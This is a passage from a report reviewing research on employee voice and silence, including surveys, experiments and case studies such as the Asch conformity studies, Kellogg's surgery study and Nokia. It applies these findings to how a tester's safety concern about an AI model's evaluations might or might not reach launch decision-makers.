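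Burris and colleagues asked whether the listener's competence also matters. They surveyed 581 sales staff at an American insurance company and received complete answers from 227. The company scored performance on sales, efficiency and customer satisfaction, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 100 to 400. For each extra point on a five-point scale of speaking up to the manager, an employee's score over the next three months was about seven points higher. The difference was nearly ten points under managers whom other managers considered highly competent, but only 2.5 points under less competent managers, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

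Speaking to less competent coworkers was linked to lower scores, while speaking to competent ones made no clear difference. The researchers controlled for performance before the survey, so these results are less likely to reflect good salespeople simply talking more. The effects are small, though, as adding both kinds of voice to the analysis explained only about 2% more of the variation in performance.

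In a second study, Burris and colleagues tracked 181 ideas that employees raised, 87 with a boss and 94 with a coworker. Two weeks later, the listeners described what they had done, and the speakers rated how much the listeners had helped put the idea into practice. Competent listeners helped more, whether they were bosses or coworkers. The competent bosses did so by finding money, time or political support, and the competent coworkers did so when they felt able to act on the idea themselves. The coworkers' advice made no clear difference.

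On average, coworkers scored as well as bosses for putting ideas into practice (4.3 and 4.2 out of 5), so a listener's usefulness doesn't depend only on rank. Daniel can probably fix the software that cut off Ruth's tests faster than a vice-president can find out who maintains it, but he can't delay the launch. The best first listener for a safety concern may depend on whether the speaker wants someone to fix a fault or make a decision.

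In this study, the researchers dropped listeners from the survey if they didn't remember the idea. This flaw matters a great deal for safety because a warning that an executive hears and forgets has failed, and a study with this design would leave it out. The researchers also obtained complete pairs from only 11% of the people they invited.

Talk among coworkers may also have effects that a performance rating doesn't measure. In *Transformational Leadership and Group Interaction as Climate Antecedents* (2008), Zohar and Tenne-Gazit studied safety climate in 45 infantry platoons, meaning what soldiers believed about the priority their leaders gave to safety. Soldiers agreed more about the climate in platoons with denser communication. The denser communication partly explained why soldiers under inspiring leaders also agreed more.

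The result fits Coleman's view of close groups, but a survey of a testing team would also have to measure what the team agrees on, because a group can agree without being cautious. For example, if everyone in a platoon knows that the commander cares only about speed, the soldiers agree perfectly.

### What message records add

Unlike surveys, message records do not depend on employees' memory or goodwill, and most companies already have them. A log of emails, chats and calls shows who contacted whom and when. To map the network, a researcher removes mass mailings and draws a tie between any two people who exchange more than a minimum number of messages in a set period, such as a month. The choice of minimum matters as much as the matching rule does in a survey. Setting it too low turns a single meeting invitation into a tie, and setting it too high leaves out pairs who write to each other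 only twice a year, even though one of those messages may be a safety warning.

In the best-known study of this kind, *The Effects of Remote Work on Collaboration among Information Workers* (2022), Yang and colleagues analysed the emails, calendars, instant messages and calls of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States during the first half of 2020. To separate the effect of remote work from other effects of the pandemic, they compared employees who had already worked from home with those who had to start when the offices closed. Remote work made the company's network more static and more divided. Employees added fewer new contacts, and the share of collaboration time they spent with people in other groups fell by about a quarter.

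This is better evidence of cause than the surveys provide, because the office closures were imposed from outside and affected almost everyone at once. It also shows that a company can weaken the links between its teams unintentionally. If the same thing happened at an AI developer, testers would lose some of their contacts in product teams and have fewer informal ways to raise a concern outside their own group. But Yang and colleagues measured collaboration, not warnings. Some of the lost contact may have been routine, and a tester who still had one good contact in the launch team might not need the others.

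Message records can also show how people communicate when something is wrong. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after years of accounting fraud, and investigators later made much of its email public. The archive covers three and a half years, according to *Social Networks*, a short trade article. In *The Paradox of Corrupt Networks* (2015), Brandy Aven used the email to compare people on corrupt projects with people on legitimate ones, and found sparser communication around the corrupt projects.

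Searching an AI developer's records for the same pattern would probably produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one project in a hundred has a serious hidden problem, and sparse communication appears in 80% of such projects and 10% of ordinary ones. Only about one in thirteen flagged projects would then have such a problem. The real proportion could be lower, because AI developers have good reasons to restrict who may discuss some projects, including protecting models from theft. Aven also studied fraud, which people deliberately hide, whereas a team that honestly underestimates a risk may discuss it openly.

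Logs also lack more basic information. A log records that Ruth messaged Daniel but not whether she asked about the test software or about lunch, and it misses Ingrid's call that evening to the chair of the advisory group, which she made from her own phone. Researchers could read the messages to learn what people discussed, but employees who found out would probably take sensitive conversations elsewhere. The ties that matter most for safety would then be the first to disappear from the map.

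### From business ideas to safety concerns

Most of this research is about suggestions, which are a different kind of message from safety concerns. *Psychometric Validation of the Dutch Version of the Promotive and Prohibitive Voice Scale* gives the standard distinction between promotive voice, which means suggesting ways to improve work, and prohibitive voice, which means expressing concern about harmful practices or behaviour. Detert and colleagues asked credit union staff about ideas to attract business and improve service, and Burris and colleagues asked insurance staff about ideas to improve results such as sales and customer satisfaction. The preschool survey comes closer to safety concerns because it covered problems, but those problems probably could not have delayed a product worth billions of dollars.

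The difference could reverse some findings. A manager can use a good sales idea and share the credit, but acting on a safety concern may mean giving up a launch date. In the credit unions, results were better when people spoke to someone with power, perhaps because the manager and the speaker wanted the same thing. If a manager at an AI developer badly wants the launch, the same power makes it easier to suppress the concern, and the manager's competence may also help.

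Performance is also a poor measure of safety. An executive can see within a year whether a branch serves its customers well, but a team that ignores a rare, serious risk may look excellent for many years. It may even look better than a careful team because it finishes sooner.

The habit of trying out an issue on a coworker first probably carries over to AI developers, since it doesn't seem to depend much on the subject. The people who described it were also professionals, including one on a chip security team, so they have more in common with AI researchers than bank tellers do. The claim that central employees speak up more has weaker support, given the preschool result and the doubt about whether being central leads people to speak up or speaking up makes them central.

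Researchers can ask about safety directly. *Employee Communication Behavior and Upward Communication*, from the Institute for Public Relations, describes a survey of 586 nurses at a large hospital in the American Midwest about speaking up on patient safety. The survey related their answers to how much control they felt they had at work and how strongly they identified with the hospital. A study of an AI developer could combine similar questions with a network map and ask what happened to each concern.

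Getting honest answers would be difficult. A network survey can't be anonymous, because the researcher needs names to draw the ties. Detert and colleagues promised their respondents confidentiality instead. According to Krackhardt and Hanson, employees are generally comfortable with senior managers seeing the results if those managers don't appear in the survey. At an AI developer, however, the survey most needs to include the senior managers who decide on releases. An outside researcher would probably have to hold the data, and even then a published map without names could reveal people's identities, just as anyone who worked at the seven-person company would know which dot was D.

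## Experiments and field studies on why people stay silent

A network map can show who tends to speak up, but not why others stay silent. To study the reasons, researchers ask employees about times they held back, or run experiments in which only some participants are given a particular reason to stay silent. The employees have real jobs at stake, but they may not know or admit their own motives. Experiments isolate causes better, but most participants are students or paid online volunteers, who lose little or nothing by speaking.

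### Fear, futility and unspoken rules

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also taking part-time business courses. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses, and most gave more than one reason.

| Reason for staying silent | Employees who gave it (out of 40) |
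|---|---|
| They were too junior, new or inexperienced | 13 |
| Others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 12 |
| The organisation's structure or culture discouraged it | 12 |
| It would damage a relationship they relied on | 11 |
| It would change nothing | 10 |
| They might lose their job or a promotion | 9 |
| It would upset or harm someone else | 8 |
| Their supervisor was unsupportive or hard to approach | 8 |

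More people mentioned a bad reputation or a damaged relationship than mentioned losing a job or promotion. One research engineer kept quiet because he didn't want to offend a partner who "gives me access to a lot of information". An advice tie can therefore be a reason for silence as well as a route for a warning. This may matter even more at an AI developer, where a good researcher can probably find another job but may stop hearing about restricted projects after losing a well-informed friend's trust.

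Milliken and colleagues offer what they call a speculative account of how the damage might build up. Once coworkers label someone a troublemaker, they take that person less seriously and leave them out of discussions. With less information and help, the person does worse work and loses more credibility. The interviews can't test this account because the study didn't compare the silent employees with similar people who had spoken up. Milliken and colleagues also told potential volunteers that the study was about raising problems with superiors, which may have attracted people with a story to tell, so the figure of 34 out of 40 is not a reliable estimate of how common silence is.

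People most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 15 people mentioned. Ethics and fairness came up in only eight interviews. But a safety concern can easily involve both performance and ethics. When Ruth, the tester in the earlier example, questions the low hacking score, she is also questioning the software that her friend Daniel helped build. Similarly, an employee of a non-profit said that staff who noticed gaps in how research was done usually didn't tell the project directors.

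The fear of speaking up has some basis. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) reviews research on what happens after people speak up, and reports that some are rejected, disparaged or even ostracized, by coworkers as well as managers. Warnings about harm may be riskier than suggestions because they make listeners defensive, and a defensive listener may not notice that the speaker means well. If a manager dismisses an idea, coworkers who see this may think less of the person who raised it.

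Employees may also stay silent because they expect speaking up to change nothing. Suppose speaking up has a downside c for the employee and a probability q of producing a change the employee values at v. A purely calculating employee speaks if q × v is greater than c. Protection from retaliation lowers c, but if q is close to zero, even a small downside is enough to keep the employee quiet. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries, in which a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence. Milliken and colleagues add that frightened people don't calculate neutrally, because fear makes bad outcomes easier to remember and therefore seem more likely.

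Some people never get as far as calculating. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, began with interviews at a large corporation and then used surveys to measure five beliefs that employees take for granted:

- Criticising a process will offend whoever created it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in public.
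- Speaking up is bad for your career.

These beliefs helped explain silence even after accounting for other known causes. They don't always feel like fear. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". An employee may therefore act on such a belief even under a manager who has never punished anyone.

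The rule about solid data is a particularly bad fit for model testing. Ruth thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the score is wrong. That isn't solid data, but it is a good reason to spend a night rerunning the tests. If testers wait until they are sure, the company will hear only about problems that someone has had the time and computing power to confirm.

A later test gave mixed results. Starbuck (2016), in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, studied 1,032 employees of an investment firm. Four of the five beliefs predicted how much people said they spoke up. But when supervisors rated the same employees, only the belief about embarrassing the boss in public clearly predicted the ratings on its own. People who hold these beliefs may describe themselves as quieter than they are, or supervisors may not notice much of what their staff tell them. Until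 someone compares the beliefs with a record of what employees actually said, it is safer to treat them as a good description of how people think about silence than as a proven cause of it.

### When everyone already knows

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet in Milliken and colleagues' interviews, 26 said that coworkers knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. In *The voice bystander effect* (2019), Hussain, Shu and colleagues argue that shared knowledge can make people less likely to raise a problem, because each person feels less responsible for speaking when others could do it. Psychologists call this the bystander effect. Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) compares it to a car that breaks down on a busy road, where every driver assumes that someone else will stop.

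In three studies, Hussain and colleagues surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, put 163 undergraduates in a simulated workplace with a hierarchy, and gave 440 working adults in the United States a written scenario. People were less willing to speak up about a problem when others also knew about it, even after the researchers controlled for whether speaking up felt safe and seemed likely to help. Removing people's fear and sense of futility may therefore not be enough to get them to speak up.

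The experiments are better evidence of cause than the survey, but their participants had no careers to protect. The survey covered people with careers at stake, but Hussain and colleagues inferred from its results that knowledge was shared and didn't measure this directly.

The volunteer's dilemma, a game theory model that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published in 1985, shows why a larger group can be worse at raising an alarm. Suppose n people know about a problem. Everyone gains b if at least one person reports it, and each person who reports it loses c, which is smaller than b. They decide separately, and each reports the problem with probability p.

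Someone who speaks gets b − c for certain. Someone who stays silent gets b if at least one of the other n − 1 people speaks, which is worth b × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹] on average. In equilibrium the two options are equally good, so

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

and the probability that nobody speaks is (c/b)ⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾.

If the personal downside of reporting a problem is half the benefit of having it reported, a person who alone knows about it always reports it. When two people know, each speaks half the time, and there is a 25% chance that neither does. With four, each speaks about 21% of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 40%. Hussain and colleagues measured only individuals' willingness to speak. Each person can become less willing while the chance that somebody speaks goes up, so their results don't prove that widely known problems are less likely to reach management.

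A clique is an ideal setting for the effect. If four testers eat lunch together and share a worry, each knows that the other three know about it. Hussain and colleagues also expected the effect to be strongest when a person's peers have good relationships with managers, because those peers could easily raise the matter themselves. If all four testers are on friendly terms with the head of safety, each has good reason to think another has already mentioned it. This is a problem for Burt's advice that a close team should have many separate contacts outside it, because those contacts create more routes for a warning but may also make each member less likely to use one.

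But unlike passing drivers, the four testers can agree over lunch that one of them will talk to the head of safety that afternoon, and the others can ask later whether it happened. Close groups may therefore be unusually bad or unusually good at passing on a shared concern, depending on whether anyone asks who will report it, and a network map wouldn't show which kind of group this is.

### Whether the team is safe

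In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Amy Edmondson measured psychological safety, a team's shared belief that nobody will punish or mock them for speaking up. She asked members how far they agreed with statements such as that their team often holds mistakes against people. Members of teams that scored higher did more to learn from their work, for example by discussing errors and asking for feedback. Those teams also tended to perform better, apparently because of this learning.

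Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from closeness, because members of a close group may avoid disagreeing to keep the peace. A group of old friends who all have ties to one another can therefore still be an unsafe place to question a launch. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, she describes a climate in which speaking up is "enabled and expected". "Expected" adds to the original definition. If a team expects objections rather than merely tolerating them, its members may be less likely to stay silent and leave the objecting to someone else (the bystander effect).

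A 2017 meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues supports the general pattern. It combined 136 samples with more than 22,000 people and linked psychological safety to sharing information and learning at work. Most of the participants were employees, so this is some of the most relevant evidence on silence, but it is weaker evidence about cause. People may speak up because the team feels safe, or the team may feel safe because people have spoken up before without bad consequences. Many studies also have the same employees rate both how safe the team feels and how much people speak up, which can inflate the link.

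People who feel safe speaking up within their team may also not feel safe speaking up outside it. Testers can discuss their doubts freely with each other and still tell the chief executive nothing. In the credit unions that Detert and colleagues studied, branches where more of the staff spoke up to one another got lower ratings. A survey of an AI developer would need separate questions about whether it is safe to raise a doubt with the team, with the product group and with the people who approve the release.

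### What one ally can do

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of male students to say aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Only one person in each group was a real participant. The others worked for Asch, and in most rounds all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the wrong answer about 37% of the time, although people who answered alone almost never made a mistake. Three people giving the wrong answer were enough to produce most of the effect.

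When Asch added one person who gave the right answer, participants' errors fell to about a quarter of that level. Errors also fell sharply when the dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's, so breaking the group's unanimity seems to have helped. If this applies to a launch meeting, a colleague who objects because the product is too expensive could make it easier for Ruth to object because the tests are unreliable.

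Asch also tested what happens when a participant loses an ally. If the ally joined the majority halfway through, the participant's errors rose to about their original level. They rose less if the ally left the room with an excuse. By analogy, when a safety researcher resigns, colleagues may keep some of their courage to dissent, while a researcher who stays and publicly changes sides may do more damage. This is a big extrapolation from an experiment about judging lines, but it suggests a distinction between leaving and changing sides that Hirschman's account of people leaving doesn't make.

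The basic effect has held up well. In 2023, Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with Swiss students, who gave the wrong answer 33% of the time. Paying them for correct answers reduced this to 25%. But raising a safety concern differs from judging the length of a line. Ruth isn't sure that she is right, so she may have good reason to take the majority's view seriously, and an ally's opinion could be more valuable to her. She also has to work with these people next week, so one ally could be too few.

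Asch's ally spoke in front of everyone, before the participant had to answer. But if Daniel privately messages Ruth that he shares her doubts and then says nothing in the meeting, she faces a unanimous room, as Asch's participants did when they had no ally.

### How speaking up spreads

In *You Speak, I Speak*, Ng, Lucianetti and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to speak up after seeing a coworker do so. They asked 661 employed people, recruited online, to imagine attending a meeting about a shortage of raw materials with a coworker called Bryan. The scenario varied whether Bryan made suggestions or stayed silent, whether he was a close friend or an acquaintance, and whether he was competent or incompetent.

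People who read that Bryan had spoken were more confident that they could make good suggestions (4.21 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.88). They were also more likely to think that doing so would benefit them (4.12 compared with 3.81). Both beliefs were correlated with a greater intention to speak. A second experiment, in which 548 people recalled a real meeting, had similar results, although the difference in expected benefit was smaller.

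Ng and colleagues then surveyed 549 pairs of coworkers in Hong Kong and Italy and found a tiny effect. Seeing a coworker speak up one standard deviation more was associated with 0.17 standard deviations more confidence, and one standard deviation more confidence was associated with speaking up 0.16 standard deviations more. Multiplied together, these give an effect through confidence of about 0.03. The effect through expected benefits is about as large, so the total is roughly a twentieth of a standard deviation. The survey was done only once, so the two coworkers may also have influenced each other or had the same encouraging boss.

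The researchers found these patterns after controlling for how warm and competent the coworker seemed, and they suggest that almost any coworker can set an example. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* combined repeated surveys of employees with an experiment, and also found that seeing a coworker speak up inspired observers to do the same.

But Bryan made harmless suggestions, and nothing bad happened to him. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees had often learned to stay silent from what happened to their coworkers. One woman at an advertising firm had seen colleagues suffer verbal abuse for raising concerns, and doubted that she was strong enough to face it. Another employee kept quiet after hearing how the boss had brushed off a colleague with the same complaint. Whether employees speak up may therefore depend less on whether a colleague spoke than on how the boss responded. If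 so, an executive who thanks the first objector in a meeting also influences the people who haven't spoken yet.

This also helps to reconcile Ng's results with those of Hussain and colleagues. Knowing that coworkers are aware of a problem seems to make people leave it to them, while seeing a coworker speak up seems to encourage people to do the same. In Granovetter's threshold model, too, people respond to what others do. When everyone in a clique privately agrees but nobody has acted, each member can leave the problem to the others and has no example of speaking up to follow.

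In a 2010 online experiment, Damon Centola tested how network structure affects whether people join a health forum. He gave 1,528 volunteers anonymous "health buddies". In some networks, a person's buddies were also connected to one another, and in others the connections were random. Whenever someone joined the forum, their buddies received a message. About 54% of people joined in the clustered networks, compared with 38% in the random ones, and people who received two messages were more likely to join than those who received one. This supports the theory of complex contagion, which Centola had developed with Macy.

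However, joining a free forum is much easier than objecting to a launch. The volunteers were strangers to one another, and nobody would have thought less of them for signing up. The experiment shows that clustering can help a behaviour spread, but not that it helps when people in the cluster might disapprove of the behaviour.

A second experiment, published by Centola and colleagues in 2018, measured how large a determined minority must be to overturn an established habit. The researchers put 194 people in ten online groups and paid them to agree, in changing pairs, on a name for a face in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one. The old name survived when these people made up less than about 25% of the group, but above that level most of the others switched.

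The one-quarter figure depends on the game, including how many past rounds players take into account, so three determined people may not be enough to change a safety team of twelve. The players also had no reason to prefer either name, whereas an executive with a launch date has a strong preference. The experiment is more relevant to habits that people keep only because they expect them of one another, such as not raising new test problems in the week before a release. A minority might change a habit like that, but it has no similar power over a release decision that the rules leave to one person, who can ignore a quarter of the staff.

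### Managers who don't ask and managers who don't notice

Employees often wait to be asked for their ideas and never are. In *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), Fast, Burris and Bartel found that managers who doubted their own competence asked for fewer ideas, apparently because they found criticism threatening. But according to UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice*, confident managers can ask even less often than insecure ones, because they take their confidence as a sign that they are right. The pattern reverses when they consider what someone else might see that they don't. Both kinds of manager could work at the same company, and an employee who isn't asked can't easily tell which kind they have.

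The manager's situation may matter as much as personality. *Why Managers Do Not Seek Voice from Employees* emphasises how much control managers have and how far ahead they look. At an AI developer, a team lead who cannot move a launch date gains little from hearing reasons to move it. The lead would have to either pass the bad news up or explain to the tester why nothing will happen. The managers between the testers and the final decision-maker would therefore be a weak point, even if the chief executive wants to hear concerns.

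Managers and employees can also disagree about how much the employee speaks up. Burris, Detert and Romney (2013) compared the two views in *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*. Employees tended to get worse performance ratings and were more likely to lose their jobs when they thought they spoke up more than their managers gave them credit for. Those whose managers gave them more credit than they gave themselves did better. These were real workplace outcomes, whereas most experiments measure intentions. But the disagreement may not have caused them, because a manager who already thinks poorly of someone may also listen less carefully.

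When the issue is a safety concern, such a disagreement can be dangerous even if nobody behaves badly. Suppose that Ruth tells her team lead on the way out of a meeting that the cut-offs in the hacking tests "look a bit odd". She has broken the unspoken rule about solid data and worried about Daniel's feelings, and she feels that she has given a warning. The lead remembers a remark about a software quirk and doesn't know that Ruth is waiting for an answer.

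## Interviews and observation inside technology firms and hospitals

Ruth's remark about the cut-offs came to nothing because of what happened after she spoke. Surveys and experiments rarely record what happens to a concern after someone raises it. To find out how colleagues take it up, change it or let it drop, researchers have to interview the people involved or spend months watching them. They can study only a few workplaces this way, and interviewees may flatter themselves, but researchers can learn the order of events and what people were trying to do.

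### Responsible for ethics, with no power to stop a launch

After scandals in the late 2010s, large technology companies began making particular employees responsible for the ethics of their products. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, call these people "ethics owners", because in corporate speech a project's owner answers for it across departments. They interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and large offices in California, and drew on their own longer observation of the industry. Two interviewees were outspoken employees who managed nobody, and the rest were team leaders or senior staff with some ethics duties. Many struggled to say where their work belonged in the hierarchy, since it overlapped with law, policy, research and product design.

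*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. All worked on "responsible AI", which often meant checking whether a system treated different groups of people fairly. Fourteen worked on it alone, and 11 volunteered on top of their official jobs. Whether they could resolve a dispute often depended on their network of high-trust relationships, and several said colleagues listened to them because they were senior.

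For the most detailed of these studies, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. The interviewees found most product teams friendly, but few interviewees could require a change, and even a friendly team could say it had no time before a launch. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about this work. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some ethics staff were at the very edge of their company's network.

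Engineers without an ethics role had similar trouble. In *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist. Insecure personal circumstances and company incentives limited what people could do about their concerns, and even engineers in fairly strong positions often failed to get them resolved.

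Many of the people in these studies had overcome the fears that keep employees silent and raised concerns, often more than once. They struggled to get someone with authority to act.

### From a worry to a decision

The sequence described here is a composite, because the interviews don't follow one concern from start to finish. A real case may skip or repeat a step.

Informal influence usually starts with finding allies. A man whom Ali and colleagues call Dave would find out who had the most influence on a product team. He then worked with the team's manager and an engineer who knew the team to decide who needed to be in the room when he presented his results. Krackhardt linked this kind of knowledge to a reputation for power. One person interviewed by Rakova and colleagues sent key colleagues screenshots of a system's worst outputs to build support. If Centola and Macy are right that people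 need to hear a risky claim from more than one source, this groundwork matters because it creates the other sources before the meeting.

The advocate also has to put the concern in terms the decision-maker cares about. Kate, another of Ali's interviewees, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead told them she was there to help them make a better product. An ethics owner in Metcalf's study adapted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for turning away problematic customers. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out, or argued that fixing a problem before launch was much cheaper than doing so afterwards.

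Translating a concern into terms the listener cares about can change the concern. James, an intern at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged, said his team had to find convincing evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. Once advocates have justified a concern by its effect on revenue, they have little left to say if the revenue argument fails. Metcalf and colleagues worry more broadly that companies may absorb ethics into older industry beliefs, such as the belief that markets know best or that every problem has a technical fix. Ingrid's "some noise in the cyber numbers" was also a translation, and it suited the listener so well that it no longer conveyed the danger.

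Allies and good arguments may still not be enough, because changing a product takes time and money. The advocate also needs a sponsor, someone with authority who will use it for another person's concern. At the companies in Ali's study, this was often a product manager, who could find time in the schedule or pay for new data from the project's budget. Competent bosses in Burris and colleagues' study helped in a similar way. Early in his career, Dave heard that the most valuable sponsor would be a chief executive who made ethics one of the company's "North Star" metrics, the few numbers it uses to guide its decisions.

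Timing also matters. Ethics staff had better experiences when teams consulted them while the product was still an idea. But teams often came to them after training the model, shortly before release, when any serious suggestion meant a delay. Scandals could also create an opening, since most of the organisations in Rakova's study acted only under pressure from the press or regulators. At several of them, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release, and only their results persuaded the organisation to set up a full-time team. Advocates who have a proposal ready when the pressure comes probably have an advantage over those who start writing one that week.

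### Ideas that survive a refusal

Ideas that are rejected at first may still be adopted later. Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno (2021), in *The Voice Cultivation Process*, observed a healthcare team with members from several professions for 31 months and recorded 208 ideas that people raised with those above them. The team rejected most of them immediately, but 49, nearly a quarter, were implemented even though they had seemed to be rejected.

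Colleagues kept these ideas under consideration by repeating them at later meetings, working out their details, vouching for them, or showing on a small scale that they could work. Some pointed out weaknesses so that the team could fix them. This criticism is easy to mistake for opposition, and a network survey limited to who supported whom might miss it.

A researcher who recorded only the leader's first response would have wrongly counted all 49 ideas as failures. Speakers can make the same mistake and give up on a concern that three colleagues are still quietly pushing. But this was a single team, and its members could wait because an idea for improving a clinic is still useful a year later. A warning about a launch is worth much less once the launch has happened.

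### Two hospitals and one rule

The best evidence on how allies win comes from surgery. For *Operating Room*, Kellogg (2009) spent 15 months observing surgeons in training at two American teaching hospitals, which she calls Advent and Bayshore. A new rule, intended partly to protect patients, limited trainees to 80 hours a week. Interns, the most junior trainees, had been working about 120. Both hospitals added a night team, and interns were supposed to hand over their unfinished routine work to that team at 6 p.m.

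This required an intern to ask a more senior trainee to do low-status work, which surgical custom forbade. Many of the senior people objected. They gossiped about interns who tried it, and some surgeons put less effort into teaching them. When interns did hand over a task, some of the night staff pretended to forget it, and senior trainees who opposed the change blamed the intern.

Before the change, interns at both hospitals didn't hand over routine work in any of the shift changes Kellogg tracked. Once practices had settled, they did so in 91% of 35 shift changes at Advent and in none of 30 at Bayshore. A shortage of supporters doesn't explain the difference, since 11 of the 17 more senior trainees Kellogg had interviewed beforehand at Bayshore supported the change, compared with 12 of 28 at Advent.

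Kellogg attributes the difference to where people could talk. At both hospitals, supporters of the change complained to one another at lunch and in the rooms where they rested. At Advent, each surgical team also met in private every afternoon, with the intern, the senior trainees and usually the night trainee present. In some months the rota happened to put only supporters on a team, so people of every rank could discuss the change without an opponent listening. At Bayshore, usually only two members came to the team meetings, which were held in the trainees' lounge while outsiders worked at the computers there.

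The table shows the percentage of meetings Kellogg observed in which she saw certain kinds of conversation. The afternoon meetings are those of teams that included no opponents.

| What people did | Lunch and rest rooms, Advent | Lunch and rest rooms, Bayshore | Afternoon meetings, Advent | Afternoon meetings, Bayshore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked about "us" and "them" | 77 | 83 | 81 | 0 |
| Compared the legitimacy of the old and new practices | 60 | 56 | 77 | 0 |
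| Identified problems with the new way of working | 0 | 0 | 61 | 0 |
| Agreed on solutions | 0 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Offered to help someone of another rank | 0 | 0 | 84 | 0 |

People built up the will to resist at lunch, but they worked out how the new system would run only in Advent's afternoon meetings. For example, an intern who no longer arrived at four in the morning had no time to write patient notes before surgery. The night trainee offered to write them, and the most senior trainee agreed that on busy nights the intern could write them later in the day. Interns could not have settled this among themselves, because the solution changed the work of three ranks.

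Two hospitals are a small sample, and Advent was the more prestigious. Kellogg argues that Advent didn't simply have a more open culture, because supporters of the change there didn't attempt it in afternoon meetings that included opponents. The hospital had also assigned people to teams at random before the year began, so the supporters hadn't chosen each other. This makes the comparison stronger than most case studies. However, Advent changed its night staffing during the year and gave one of the night posts to an intern. Handing work to a fellow intern is less awkward than handing it to a superior, so some of the 91% may be due to the new staffing, although pressure from the supporters may have helped bring it about.

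A safety team's private chat channel probably resembles the lunch table. Testers can agree there that a launch is premature and encourage one another, but they can't decide who will rerun the tests or how the launch team will use the extra week. For that they need a small meeting with a launch planner, the engineer who maintains the tests and someone close to the decision-maker. In network terms, such a meeting creates a wide bridge between groups for an hour a day. Unlike many testers, the advocates at Advent also had a rule on their side and department heads who wanted it to succeed. Their opponents were in the middle of the hierarchy. If the chief executive of an AI developer wants to launch, he or she may turn down even a well-prepared request from such a meeting.

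### When every layer softens the news

At Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, bad news didn't reach the top even though there was a formal route for it. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) is based on 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts about 2005 to 2010, when Nokia failed to produce a phone to match Apple's iPhone. The top managers knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch. They were frightened of it and demanded faster work. The middle managers were more frightened of their superiors and of one another than of the iPhone, and they promised things they privately doubted they could deliver.

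The interviewees described how this worked. One said that a supervisor had told staff to move the points on a chart before showing it to executives. Another remembered a meeting about an absurdly optimistic deadline. His heart raced at the thought of objecting, and he kept quiet. A software team hid a delay because it expected another team to miss the deadline first, and it could then ask for six more weeks without taking the blame. Executives gave responsibility to people who promised more and took it away from people who objected. One top manager recalled that people always said a phone was a month or two from completion, but the products came out one or two years late. Because the executives thought success was close, they kept up the pressure, which made honest reporting even harder.

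Some managers weren't afraid. One software leader had worked at Nokia for more than 15 years, made important innovations and earned millions of euros. He confronted top managers directly and, according to a colleague, was "completely sidelined". A well-paid AI researcher who could find another job within a week may be more like him than like his nervous colleagues. His case suggests that financial security can help people raise concerns without ensuring that anyone acts on them.

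The executives' limited knowledge of software made the problem worse, because they couldn't tell from a demonstration how much work remained and had to believe what people told them. Vuori and Huy point out that Steve Jobs also frightened managers at Apple but knew the iPhone's technology well enough that they could hardly mislead him. They base this on published accounts, not their own study of Apple. If they are right, an executive at an AI developer who can read test logs depends less on go-betweens, and a frightened team has less room to hide a problem.

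Vuori and Huy did their interviews from 2012 to 2014, when Nokia's decline was already well known, so managers who had misjudged the iPhone might have preferred to remember being afraid. To guard against this, the researchers asked about specific events, compared accounts from people at different levels and looked at documents from the time. They also sent a summary to 331 former Nokia managers and asked especially for disagreement. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main findings, but the 294 who did not reply may have remembered events differently or had no interest. The evidence that fear distorted reports is therefore fairly good. It is much harder to know how far the distortion caused Nokia's decline, because the study has no comparable company where managers felt safe.

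Nokia's silence was reversible, at least among top managers. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) covers the company through 2013. According to Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear*, a new board appointed in 2012 got top managers to voice opinions they had suppressed. The board had power over those managers, whereas the ethics staff at technology companies had to get people to listen without such authority.

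### What the work does to the people who do it

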